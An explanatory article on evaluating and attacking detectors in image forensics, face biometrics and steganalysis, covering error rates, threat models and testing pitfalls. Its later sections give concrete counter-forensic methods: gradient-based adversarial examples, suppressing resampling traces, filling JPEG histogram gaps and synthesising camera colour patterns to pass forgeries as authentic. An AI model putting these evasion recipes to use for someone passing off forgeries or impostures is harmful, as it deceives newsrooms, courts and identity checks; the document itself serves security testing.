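# Adversarial attacks on detectors in multimedia forensics, biometrics and steganalysis

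## What the three kinds of detector decide

Multimedia forensics, biometrics and steganalysis are branches of signal processing that sort signals into normal and forbidden ones. A forensic tool examines a photograph, video or sound recording for signs of editing or artificial generation. A biometric system compares a face, fingerprint or voice with a stored record of the person someone claims to be. A steganalyser searches for images that carry a hidden message. In all three fields, some people profit when the detector is wrong. An adversarial attack is an attempt to cause such an error by altering the signal, the object in front of the sensor, or the data from which the detector learns. In *Information Forensics and Security*, a review of twenty-five years of research, Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) treat the presence of an adversary as the feature that unites these otherwise quite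 different fields.

All three kinds of detector can be described as hypothesis tests. The detector chooses between H0, the hypothesis that a signal is normal, and H1, the hypothesis that it is forbidden. A forbidden signal may be a forgery, an impostor's face or an image with a hidden message. A false alarm occurs when the detector chooses H1 for a normal signal, and a missed detection occurs when it chooses H0 for a forbidden one.

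### A photograph in a newsroom

In January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota. About half an hour later the White House posted a version in which Levy Armstrong was in tears. According to the digital rights group EFF, the New York Times ran both versions through a detector from Resemble.AI, which rated Noem's picture as real and found signs of manipulation in the other. H0 here is that the picture is an authentic record of the scene, and the detector was right about both pictures.

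The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) describes a check of the altered picture with SynthID, a Google system that looks for a hidden marker added by Google's own AI tools. The first run found the marker, but a later run rated the same picture authentic, which was a missed detection. Google did not explain the difference.

That kind of marker is a watermark, which someone adds on purpose. Many forensic tools instead rely on traces, which are statistical side effects of taking or editing a picture. For example, a typical camera sensor measures only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. This leaves a faint periodic pattern across the whole photograph, and an object pasted in from elsewhere tends to break it. In *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, Verdoliva (2020) dates one of the first detectors of such breaks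 to 2005.

Böhme and Kirchner (2016), in *Media Forensics*, write the test as

H0: X ~ pₐ  against  H1: X ≁ pₐ,

where X is the suspect image and pₐ is the probability distribution of authentic images. Nobody knows pₐ, and arguably nobody could. Analysts therefore test assumptions about authentic images one at a time, such as the colour pattern, and a human expert picks the methods and interprets the results.

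People can also disagree about what belongs in H0. Publishers resize and compress nearly every picture they run, so a rule that rejects all processing would reject almost every published picture. *Counter-Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2012) distinguishes between original, plausible (legitimately processed) and manipulated images. Whether a plausible image counts as authentic depends on the setting. A judge may accept compressed photographs of a traffic accident that a driver emailed to an insurer, but signs of compression would raise suspicion in files presented as untouched originals.

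A photograph of the congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father raised this ambiguity in December 2026 because it carried an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) traced the watermark to an edit that protected the family's privacy. Flagging the photograph was a correct detection if H0 means "no AI tool touched this file", but a false alarm if H0 means "this scene took place".

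Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector marked five images from politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. A Reuters analysis found the opposite error in Meta's detector, which routinely missed the company's own AI images after a simple crop (The News International, *Meta AI detector fails to spot its own cropped images*, 2026).

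### A face at a border gate

A border gate photographs a traveller, and a program called a matcher compares the photograph with a stored one, such as the picture from a visa application. The matcher tests whether the traveller is the claimed person. Under H0 the two pictures show the same person, and under H1 the traveller is an impostor. The matcher computes a similarity score and accepts the traveller if the score reaches a threshold.

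To measure the false non-match rate, NIST, the US standards institute that evaluates such programs, takes N pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person, and divides the number of scores below the threshold by N. This is a false-alarm rate. A false match, where two different people pass as one, is a missed detection, though many biometrics engineers would call it a false positive because they treat a match as the positive outcome. Border tests allow few false matches. The face recognition company ROC (2025) describes a NIST comparison that holds the false match rate at one in a million and ranks programs by their false non-match rate.

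Even an excellent matcher may accept a printed photograph of the right person, since the print does show that person. A separate spoof detector tests whether a live face is in front of the camera, regardless of whose face it is. Its forbidden class is the presentation attack, such as a mask, a printed face or a replayed video. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, link the need for spoof detectors to remote services, such as banking from home, where no attendant watches the capture. Some attackers of these services want to impersonate an account holder. Other attackers, for instance at the door of a casino, want to avoid recognition. In that case the spoof detector's two classes stay the same, but the matcher's are swapped. Against a watch list, the matcher's forbidden class is "a listed person", so a failure to match is a missed detection.

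The US Department of Homeland Security tested face matching and spoof detection separately in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. In matching selfies to identity documents, 10 of 16 systems met all the department's minimum thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Spoof detection results were much worse. Only one of twelve passive detectors, which require no action from the user, met the threshold for missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That detector missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of live users. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a vendor's matching accuracy alone about how well its system detects masks and replays.

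### An image that may hold a message

Suppose an analyst suspects an employee of sending documents out of a company hidden in holiday photographs. Steganography hides data by changing pixel values, or the compressed data in a JPEG file, so slightly that nobody notices. A common test setting is 0.4 hidden bits per pixel. In a greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels, that is about 105,000 bits, or roughly 13,000 characters of text.

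The research literature names the sender Alice, the receiver Bob and the analyst the Warden. The Warden does not need to read the message, because steganography has failed as soon as anyone detects its use. Under H0 the image is a cover, drawn from a distribution P꜀; under H1 it is a stego image, drawn from Pₛ. Barni and colleagues give the usual measure of the gap between the two, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

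D(P꜀ ‖ Pₛ) = Σ P꜀(x) log [P꜀(x) / Pₛ(x)].

The sum runs over all possible images x, and its value limits how well any detector the Warden builds can perform. If the value is zero, the two distributions are identical and the Warden can only guess. Alice never quite reaches zero with real photographs, because she does not know P꜀ exactly either. Böhme and Kirchner apply the same measure to forgeries, with authentic and counterfeit images in place of covers and stego images.

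| Detector | H0 (normal) | H1 (forbidden) | False alarm | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic tool | Authentic image | Forged image | Authentic image flagged | Forgery accepted |
| Face matcher | Claimed person | Impostor | False non-match | False match |
| Spoof detector | Live face | Presentation attack | Live user rejected (rate: BPCER) | Attack accepted (rate: APCER) |
| Steganalyser | Cover image | Stego image | Cover flagged | Stego image accepted |

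### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. If both distributions were known, the best score would be the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal under H1 divided by its probability under H0. Real detectors approximate this ratio. From here on, a higher score means "more likely forbidden", so a matcher's similarity score has to change sign.

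For example, a detector might give five normal images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and five forbidden images scores of 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that score above the threshold, and the missed-detection rate is the share of forbidden images that score below it. The total error is the average of the two rates, which equals the share of wrong decisions when half of all images are forbidden.

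| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Missed-detection rate | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 40% | 20% |

The total error is the same in every row, but a border agency and a newspaper would be unlikely to consider the three settings equivalent. Total error is also misleading when forgeries are rare. If 10 of 1,000 pictures on a news desk are forged, the middle threshold catches 8 of them but also flags 198 genuine pictures.

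The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden signal scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The ten images form 25 such pairs, and the forbidden image scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even a high AUC does not show how many attacks get through at the one threshold a real system uses. In the Homeland Security tests, one detector accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of live users, over the limit of 5%.

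### The gradient and the adversarial example

For many years researchers designed by hand the features, or measurements, used to compute a detector's score. Steganalysts built "rich models", large collections of statistics about the noise in an image, and the winners of a 2013 image forensics challenge borrowed them to find forgeries. Convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from labelled examples, then reduced errors further. According to the record Barni and colleagues show for one well-known hiding method, the progress from 2011 to 2016 came from rich models, and the progress in 2017 and 2018 came from networks.

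Networks also make an attacker's calculation easy. The gradient of a score is a list with one number per pixel, and each number is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training a network already requires calculations of this kind, by a procedure called back-propagation, and anyone who holds the network can run the same procedure on an image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that the classifier errs. The simplest recipe takes one step:

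x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the "forbidden" score at x).

Each pixel moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the score.

For example, a detector might score a three-pixel image as 0.4x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ and flag it when the score exceeds 12. An image with pixel values (100, 120, 90) scores 40 − 36 + 9 = 13, so the detector flags it. The gradient is (0.4, −0.3, 0.1) and its signs are (+, −, +). With ε = 1 the score falls to 12.2, which is still above the threshold. With ε = 2 the image becomes (98, 122, 88), the score falls to 11.4, and the detector accepts it.

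Random changes of the same size do much worse. Of the eight ways to move each pixel up or down by 2, only two bring the score below 12. The difference grows with the size of the image. If a million pixels carry equal weight, the gradient step moves the score about a thousand times as far as typical random noise of the same strength, because its small contributions add up instead of mostly cancelling.

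Barni and colleagues use a variant that steps along the gradient itself, so pixels with larger weights change more. This keeps the overall change as small as possible, while the sign version limits the change to any single pixel. For a linear score like the one above, a single step is exact. A network's score surface is curved, so attackers usually take several small steps, recomputing the gradient each time.

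### Average error and the deliberate attacker

An error rate is an average over a set of collected signals, but an attacker does not pick signals at random. A detector can give the same answer however often a laboratory adds random noise to a million-pixel image, yet change its answer after a single gradient step that is no more visible. Böhme and Kirchner therefore separate robustness, which is reliability under legitimate processing, from security, which is reliability against someone who intends to deceive. They observed that most forensic researchers reported how accuracy declined with stronger JPEG compression, which is a fair guide to robustness but gives almost no information about security. Tests that include real attacks have a similar but narrower limit. Ngan and colleagues ran 82 spoof detectors from 45 developers against masks, prints and other attacks, but all the attack types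 were already public, so developers could have prepared for each of them.

Steganalysis researchers have always had to consider an adversary, because hiding and detecting only make sense against each other. In the neighbouring field of watermarking, researchers in the 1990s worked mainly on keeping the mark invisible and the message intact, and rigorous security evaluation became standard only in the 2000s. Biometrics researchers had to consider attackers because people show their faces and leave their fingerprints everywhere, and neither can be replaced if stolen. Once manufacturers had put biometric sensors into almost every smart device, presentation attacks became a main research topic, alongside the protection of stored templates.

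Forensics was slower to consider attackers. In 2012 Böhme and Kirchner judged many of its algorithms easy to deceive because their designers had not considered an intelligent forger, and they asked the inventors of every new method to present an attack on it as well. They were somewhat reassured that nobody had yet published an attack on forensic tools based on machine learning. But Szegedy and colleagues soon showed that adversarial examples affect virtually any deep network, and in 2023 Barni and colleagues wrote that such attacks easily fool deep forensic detectors, especially those that rely on faint low-level traces.

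## Setting up a security test: the attacker, the limits and the measurements

Testing a claim that a detector "resists attack" requires specifying which attacks the claim covers. An attacker who may replace the whole picture or rewrite the detector's code will always win. Testers therefore start with a threat model, which describes the attacker and what the attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, since a security claim without one is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

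### Describing the attacker

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, ask a designer to write down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and then work out that attacker's best strategy. Capability covers two distinct things, the attacker's access to the detector and the changes the attacker may make to a signal.

The goal is the error the attacker wants. Biggio and colleagues distinguish an integrity violation, when forbidden signals get through, an availability violation, when legitimate users lose access, and a privacy violation, when the attacker extracts confidential information such as a user's biometric trait. Most published attacks on forensic tools aim at missed detections, but a politician caught on a genuine recording might prefer a false alarm. The description should also state whether the attacker needs one particular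 signal to pass, such as a forged contract, or as many as possible.

Knowledge has five parts in this scheme: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the detector gives on signals the attacker submits. Barni, Stamm and Tondi (2018), in *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, divide attacks on forensic tools by how much of this the attacker has. With perfect knowledge, the attacker can search directly for the smallest change that flips the decision. With limited knowledge, there are three options:

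- An attacker who knows only the features can try to alter an image so that every detector built on those features fails.
- An attacker who knows part of the design can build a surrogate detector, attack that, and hope the result transfers to the real one.
- An attacker who knows almost nothing can recompress, resize or filter the image and hope that the traces disappear. Barni, Stamm and Tondi call this laundering.

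*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) points out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least what task it performs and that its input is pixels.

The usual standard for the attacker's knowledge is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the tester assumes that the attacker knows how the whole system works, apart from a small secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues add that the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Böhme and Kirchner give a reason specific to forensics for following the principle. A secret technique is unlikely to stay secret, because evidence that leads to a conviction has to withstand scrutiny by independent experts, who would learn the method in the process.

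A security test needs to describe the attacker's access in more detail than the labels "white-box" and "black-box" provide. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that earlier papers used these labels for different situations. A black-box attacker might see the detector's exact score, only an accept-or-reject answer, or nothing at all, and might have ten queries or a million. The point of access also matters, because someone who holds a mask up to a camera controls the signal less precisely than someone who uploads a file.

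Attacks fall into two families according to when the attacker has access. Attacks at test time, also called exploratory or evasion attacks, change only the signals the detector receives. Attacks on training, also called causative or poisoning attacks, corrupt the data from which the detector learns. Training attacks can continue after a product ships. For example, *Adversarial Biometric Recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) includes an attack on the stored templates of an adaptive face recognition system, which keeps learning while in use.

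The last item is the set of changes the attacker may make. For digital images, testers usually set a distortion budget ε and require D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original signal x and the attacked signal x′. Two common choices for D are the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the earlier example, the attacker changed the values of three pixels by 2 each, which gives an L∞ distance of 2 and an L2 distance of √12, or about 3.5.

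These budgets are convenient, but they describe few real attackers. A forger has no reason to stay within two brightness levels of the first version of a forgery, and a pixel budget doesn't apply to a silicone mask. Carlini and colleagues defend the budgets on the grounds that a detector that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although passing this test doesn't rule out failure against other attacks.

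### What counts as a successful attack

For Böhme and Kirchner, an attack on image forensics turns an image I into a new image J, and it succeeds if

decide(J) ≠ decide(I),

where "decide" is the forensic algorithm, subject to two constraints. Under the semantic constraint, I and J must have the same meaning. Under the computational constraint, the attacker must have a non-negligible chance of finding the necessary change within a stated amount of computation.

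Suppose a forger erases a person from a photograph and then hides the traces of the erasure. The erasure changes the picture's meaning, but under this definition it happens before the attack, which starts with the forged picture with its traces (I) and produces the forged picture without them (J). The semantic constraint requires the concealment to leave the forged scene intact, so blurring the picture until nobody can recognise it would violate it. Böhme and Kirchner assume a way to measure the difference in meaning between two images. In practice, testers usually use pixel distances or human viewers instead.

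The computational constraint rules out an attacker who tries every possible image, but a tester can easily set the limit too low. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner object to limits such as a few thousand attack steps. They argue that a detector that takes ten seconds to attack is no more secure than one that can be attacked equally effectively in one second. A sensible limit is based on the computing power a real attacker could have.

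Fooling one detector is weak evidence that an attack will fool another. Böhme and Kirchner therefore define a stronger property, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between attacked forgeries and authentic images. Nobody can calculate that divergence for real photographs, so a practical test covers only the detectors the tester runs.

Böhme and Kirchner also classify attacks in three ways, each of which affects how to set up a test. The first is whether an attack exploits weak robustness or weak security. If ordinary compression removes a forensic trace, a forger needs no special skill, and the detector is neither robust nor secure. However, a forger who launders a file this way can no longer pass it off as an untouched original.

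Attacks can also be targeted or universal. A targeted attack exploits a weakness of one known algorithm. A universal attack is meant to keep as many statistical properties of the image plausible as possible, so that unknown algorithms fail too. (Barni, Stamm and Tondi use "universal" more narrowly, for attacks on all detectors that share a set of features.) Applying every known targeted attack in turn does not usually produce a universal one, because the attacks interfere with each other. For example, one attack uses a median filter and added noise to hide the block edges left by JPEG compression. It worked well against one detector of block edges, but when Böhme and Kirchner wrote, nobody had tried it against a detector of median filtering.

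A post-processing attack alters a finished forgery, while an integrated attack changes the tool that makes the forgery so that the traces never form. For example, a resizing program might add small random shifts to avoid the periodic pattern that resizing normally leaves, or a camera might run altered firmware. A tester can apply a post-processing attack to an existing collection of forgeries, but has to make new forgeries to test an integrated attack. Böhme and Kirchner see steganography as closer to the integrated kind, since the sender designs the hiding method to be inconspicuous from the start.

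### A threat description for each field

The table below gives one threat description per field. The one for multimedia forensics comes from *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which proposes a detector of AI-generated images. The one for biometrics comes from a test of a combined face and fingerprint system by Biggio and colleagues. The one for steganalysis is adapted from *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026). That paper studies the analyst's problem, so the column restates its set-up from the sender's side.

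| | AI-image detector | Face and fingerprint system | JPEG steganalyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A generated image passes as real | An impostor passes as one chosen user | An image with a message passes as a cover |
| Knowledge | Other detectors, but not the target | The user's identity and the traits in use, but not the decision rule | The sender's own camera and editing steps, which the analyst does not know |
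| Access | None to the target; test time only | The sensors, at test time, without feedback | Test time only, without queries |
| Permitted changes | Regenerate the image, or add changes computed on other detectors | Present a perfect copy of one trait | Choose the source, and hide one bit per non-zero AC coefficient (a JPEG value that stores detail) |
| What must survive | Visual quality and content | A match with the chosen user | The message |
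| Left out | Full knowledge of the target, and attacks adapted to it | Copies of both traits, and imperfect copies | Hiding methods unknown to the analyst |

The bottom row matters as much as the others. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* expressly excludes attackers with full knowledge and attackers who optimise against the target itself, so a buyer could conclude nothing from good results under that description about an attacker who obtains a copy of the detector.

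The biometric test showed that an impostor can get past a combined face and fingerprint system by faking only one trait, contrary to a common belief that both are needed. Biggio and colleagues used real match scores from 517 people. At the chosen threshold, the system accepted 90% of genuine users and one in 1,000 ordinary impostors. They then simulated a perfect copy of one trait by replacing the impostor's score for that trait with the genuine user's score. The system accepted 10% of impostors with a copied face and about 70% with a copied fingerprint. Perfect copies are a pessimistic assumption, as Biggio and colleagues acknowledge, so real fakes would probably succeed less often.

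### Fixing the threshold and reporting both errors

Biggio and colleagues compared the error rates before and after the attack at the same threshold. If a tester moves the threshold after seeing the attack, the measured error rates no longer apply to the detector as deployed.

In the earlier threshold example with ten images, the detector had a 20% false-alarm rate and a 20% missed-detection rate at a threshold of 0.45. If an attack lowers every forbidden image's score by 0.3, the missed-detection rate rises to 60% and the false-alarm rate stays at 20%. A tester could bring missed detections back to 20% by lowering the threshold to 0.15, but the detector would then flag four of the five normal images. A tester who then reported only the detection rate could claim that the attack had no effect.

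The threshold should also come from data that play no other part in the test. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that a detector of AI-generated faces was 97.0% accurate when they chose the threshold on the test images themselves and 96.4% accurate when they chose it on separate images. The test used 2,000 images of a single kind, and the gap would probably be larger with fewer or more varied images.

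A single accuracy figure can make a useless detector look good. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark of deepfake detectors, 79% of the images are fake, so a detector that labels every image fake is right 79% of the time. Three detectors recognised almost none of the real images as real. Another, DRCT, ranked fakes above real images better than any other open-source detector in the benchmark, yet missed many fakes because its default threshold for labelling an image fake was so strict.

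*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports the share of fakes a system detects when its false-alarm rate is 1%, alongside the AUC. This measure also suits a security test. The tester sets the threshold so that 1% of normal signals cause an alarm, then keeps it fixed during the attacks.

### How many alarms are right

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when forgeries are rare. Suppose a detector with that rate catches 95% of forgeries, and a platform uses it to check one million files, 1,000 of which are forged. The detector flags 950 forged files and 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine ones, so only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms are correct.

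If the forgers attack the detector and cut its detection rate to 20%, it flags 200 forgeries and still flags 9,990 genuine files, so about 2% of the flagged files are forgeries.

| | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries flagged | 950 | 200 |
| Forgeries accepted | 50 | 800 |
| Genuine files flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 2% |
| Forgeries among accepted files | 1 in about 20,000 | 1 in about 1,200 |

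The general formula, which *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives for AI-generated media, is

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of forged files, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When π is small, f matters far more than a few points of d. In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before half of the alarms were right.

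The AUC does not depend on the base rate π. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) give the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of its interventions are correct, but if one in 10,000 is, only 0.9% are. They recommend reporting results for a range of plausible base rates, because operators rarely know the true one. An attacker can also change the base rate, for instance by submitting thousands of forgeries in one day.

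Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A bank might gladly make ten phone calls to stop one fraudulent transfer, but a newspaper would have a serious problem if it publicly called ten photographs fake and nine were real.

### Plotting success against the attacker's budget

If a tester reports results at only one distortion budget, readers may suspect that the tester picked a convenient one. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the budget, from zero, which gives the error rate without an attack, up to the point where every attack succeeds.

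*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) contains curves of this kind for three detectors. Their AUC generally fell to 0.5, the level of random guessing, or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, which allows each pixel to change by three or four brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Curves can also change which detector a buyer should prefer. Biggio and colleagues compared eight spam filters that performed about equally well on ordinary email, then let a simulated spammer add or disguise a growing number of words in each message. One filter, which used 20,000 word features, held up clearly better than the others, but all eight failed completely once the spammer could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words.

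The horizontal axis depends on the field and the attack. For steganalysis it can be the length of the hidden message, and for poisoning the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If attackers can query the detector, a second curve should show their success against the number of queries. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries are not unusual. A limit of 100 queries per account may help against such attacks, but only if attackers cannot easily open a thousand accounts.

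When the attacker has no fixed limit on distortion, every attack should eventually succeed, so the success rate is uninformative. The useful measure is then the distortion needed for success, usually reported as a mean or median over the test images.

### The worst attack and the average

Testers normally run several attacks and report a success rate for each. This understates the danger if different attacks work on different images. Suppose a test uses ten forgeries, numbered 1 to 10. A gradient attack gets numbers 1 to 4 past the detector, and recompression gets numbers 4 to 7 past it. Each attack has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each forgery succeeds with seven of the ten. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this per-example rate, which takes the detector's worst result on each image and then averages over images.

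The figure depends on the attacker being able to tell which attack worked. This is reasonable to assume of someone who has a copy of the detector or can query it. An attacker with a single attempt and no feedback has to choose one method, so the 40% figure is more realistic in that case. A report that gives both figures lets readers use the one that fits their threat model.

Random testing is a poor way to assess a detector's security because it can easily miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. If a detector fails on one input in a billion, a test with a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, according to Carlini and colleagues.

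### Testing on unfamiliar sources

A detector may fail without any attack when the images come from a camera, editing program or generator that was absent from its training data. Steganalysts call this cover-source mismatch, and they have precise measures for it. The intrinsic difficulty of a source is the error rate of a detector trained and tested on that source. The regret is the extra error from training on a different one:

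regret = error (trained on S, tested on T) − error (trained on T, tested on T).

Abecidan and colleagues measured regret on photographs from three Flickr users, whose editing habits they did not know. They had trained the detectors on other photographs with the same JPEG quantisation table, the set of numbers that determines how coarsely a JPEG file rounds its values. The regret was between 30 and 45 percentage points. For the worst source, a Canon camera, a detector trained on matching images had an error rate of 1%, so the mismatched detector's was about 46%, barely better than guessing.

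They then used 500 unlabelled images from each user to learn a filter that imitated the user's editing, and trained new detectors on images processed with it. This reduced the regret to 6–9 points for two of the cameras, but only to 24–27 points for the Canon.

Mismatch is a robustness problem that an attacker can exploit. A mismatched detector is less sensitive, so a sender who chooses an unusual source can hide longer messages without being caught. A threat model for steganalysis should therefore let the sender choose the camera and the editing steps.

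Singh and colleagues found an even larger drop in forensics. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on 2,000 real and generated faces, but 0.456 on 80 screenshots. Because there are so few screenshots, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.59, so the detector may be better or worse than guessing on them.

The explanation is also uncertain. The researchers found that all the real images in the face collection had one JPEG quantisation table and all the generated images had another, so a program could sort them correctly from the file headers alone. The detector may have relied partly on compression, which the screenshots did not reveal, or it may not recognise newer generators. To find out, someone would have to compress both classes identically and repeat the test.

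New generators appear all the time, so a fair test leaves some out of the training data. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) trains detectors on art from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1, then tests them on art from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without retraining them or adjusting the threshold.

### Common errors and how to spot them

Many flawed tests can be recognised from their results, because some results are logically impossible for a well-run attack. An attacker with a large budget can always use only part of it, so success should never fall as the budget grows. In the test of three reconstruction-based detectors, one detector's AUC rose slightly at larger budgets in one setting. This suggests that a better attack exists, which is unsurprising because the researchers computed theirs without reference to the detector.

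An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can also use every black-box method, so white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. When they do worse, the usual cause is gradient masking. Part of the detector, such as a rounding step, makes its gradients useless to the attacker, although adversarial examples still exist.

| Error in the test | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
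| The attack contains a mistake | Success falls as the budget grows, or stays below 100% without any budget limit |
| The attack stops too early | Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate |
| Masked gradients mislead the attack | Black-box attacks or random noise succeed where white-box attacks fail |
| The tester runs only the attack used in training | The detector looks nearly perfect, then fails against a different attack |
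| The two classes differ in file format | A program that reads only file headers can separate them |
| One class dominates the test set | Accuracy is high, but the error rate for the smaller class is close to 100% |
| The software records failures as "normal" | Many scores are exactly zero, especially for damaged or unusual files |

An early version of the system built by Singh and colleagues had the last of these faults. Whenever a detector could not read an image, it returned 0.0, which the rest of the software treated as "certainly real". The researchers replaced the zeros with a marker for missing data, but the combined system then gave a 99.85% probability that a single-pixel image was AI-generated, even though four of the five scores were missing and the fifth was 0.019, which means "almost certainly real". Security testers should include broken and oddly shaped files, because if a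 system accepts whatever it cannot read, a forger can get a fake accepted by making the detector crash.

Missing figures are another warning sign. Böhme and Kirchner describe an attack that hides earlier JPEG compression. Its inventors reported how rarely a detector caught the attacked images, but they left out the false-alarm rate and the detection rate for comparable images without the attack, so readers could not tell exactly how much the attack had achieved.

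A detector can pass all these checks and still be insecure. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their much longer checklist. They also note that some of the strongest defences they knew of did not satisfy every item. They consider adaptive attacks more important than the checklist. In these attacks, the tester studies the particular defence and tries to break it.

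## Testing detectors of editing and camera origin

Editing leaves forensic traces, such as the regular pattern that resizing creates. It also tends to destroy traces left by the camera. A forger may therefore try to erase the signs of editing, restore camera traces, or both.

Testers often measure how much such an attack changes a picture with the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e),

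where e is the root-mean-square change in the pixel values, on the scale from 0 to 255. Higher values mean less change. At 40 decibels (dB) the typical change is about 2.5 brightness levels, and at 30 dB it is about 8.

### Periodic correlations left by resizing

A forger who pastes a person into a photograph usually has to resize the person first. Suppose a program doubles the width of a row of pixels with the values 10, 20 and 40 by inserting the average between each pair, which gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40. Each new pixel is exactly the average of its two neighbours, but the original 20 is not. A detector can therefore predict each pixel from its neighbours and record the errors. In a resized picture, the errors rise and fall at regular intervals. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, shows this regularity as sharp peaks.

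Böhme and Kirchner describe a resizing method that uses randomness to suppress the peaks:

1. The program applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and subtracts the result from the original. This leaves only the fine detail.
2. It resizes the fine detail, shifting each position slightly at random before it interpolates. Near sharp edges it makes the shifts smaller, because they would cause visible jitter.
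3. It resizes the original picture in the ordinary way and applies a median filter to the result. This keeps the coarse structure and removes the periodic pattern.
4. It adds the two parts together.

In tests on up to 200 images, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector still flagged 10–20% of the attacked images in some settings. The attacked images had a PSNR of 30–40 dB for scaling and about 40 dB for rotation, measured against conventionally processed versions. Böhme and Kirchner suspect that the method leaves new traces, since other detectors can recognise median filtering.

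### Gaps left by JPEG compression

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, each with a strength called a coefficient. The encoder divides each coefficient by a number q from the quantisation table and rounds the result. If q is 10 for one pattern, a coefficient of 23 becomes 2, and the decoder turns it back into 20. After decompression, the coefficients for that pattern therefore cluster around multiples of 10. Their histogram has spikes with gaps between them, whereas the histogram of a never-compressed photograph is smooth. An examiner can use the gaps to detect a JPEG picture that someone has saved in an uncompressed format and presented as the camera's original.

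An attacker can fill the gaps with noise. In never-compressed photographs, the coefficients for most patterns roughly follow a Laplace distribution,

f(x) = (λ/2) exp(−λ|x|),

which has a sharp peak at zero. The attacker estimates λ from the spikes, then moves each coefficient at random so that the histogram follows this curve. A coefficient of 20 may end up anywhere between about 15 and 25, with values nearer zero more likely. No such model exists for the coefficient that records a block's average brightness, so the attacker spreads its values evenly.

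The inventors tested the attack on 244 images. A detector recognised the earlier compression in 4% of the attacked images first compressed at JPEG quality 90, 7% of those at quality 70 and 18% of those at quality 50. Böhme and Kirchner criticised these results for lacking a false-alarm rate. Later papers disputed the picture quality and the claim that the attack was undetectable. Never-compressed photographs have other properties besides a smooth histogram for each pattern, and a detector can test for those.

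### A synthetic trace that looks too authentic

Filtering a picture destroys the periodic colour pattern that a camera creates when it fills in missing colours. A forger can restore the pattern by discarding two of the three colour values at each pixel and interpolating them again. Böhme and Kirchner describe a method that alters the picture less. It searches for the picture that satisfies the camera's interpolation rule and differs least from the forgery.

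One experiment used three sets of 1,000 images: originals, manipulated images, and manipulated images with a synthetic colour pattern. The detector gave higher scores to images with a stronger camera pattern, and a threshold of 0.4 perfectly separated the originals from the manipulated images without a synthetic pattern. Every image with a synthetic pattern passed as authentic. However, these images tended to score higher than the originals, probably because a real camera processes the picture further after interpolation, which weakens the pattern, while the synthetic pattern is not weakened in this way.

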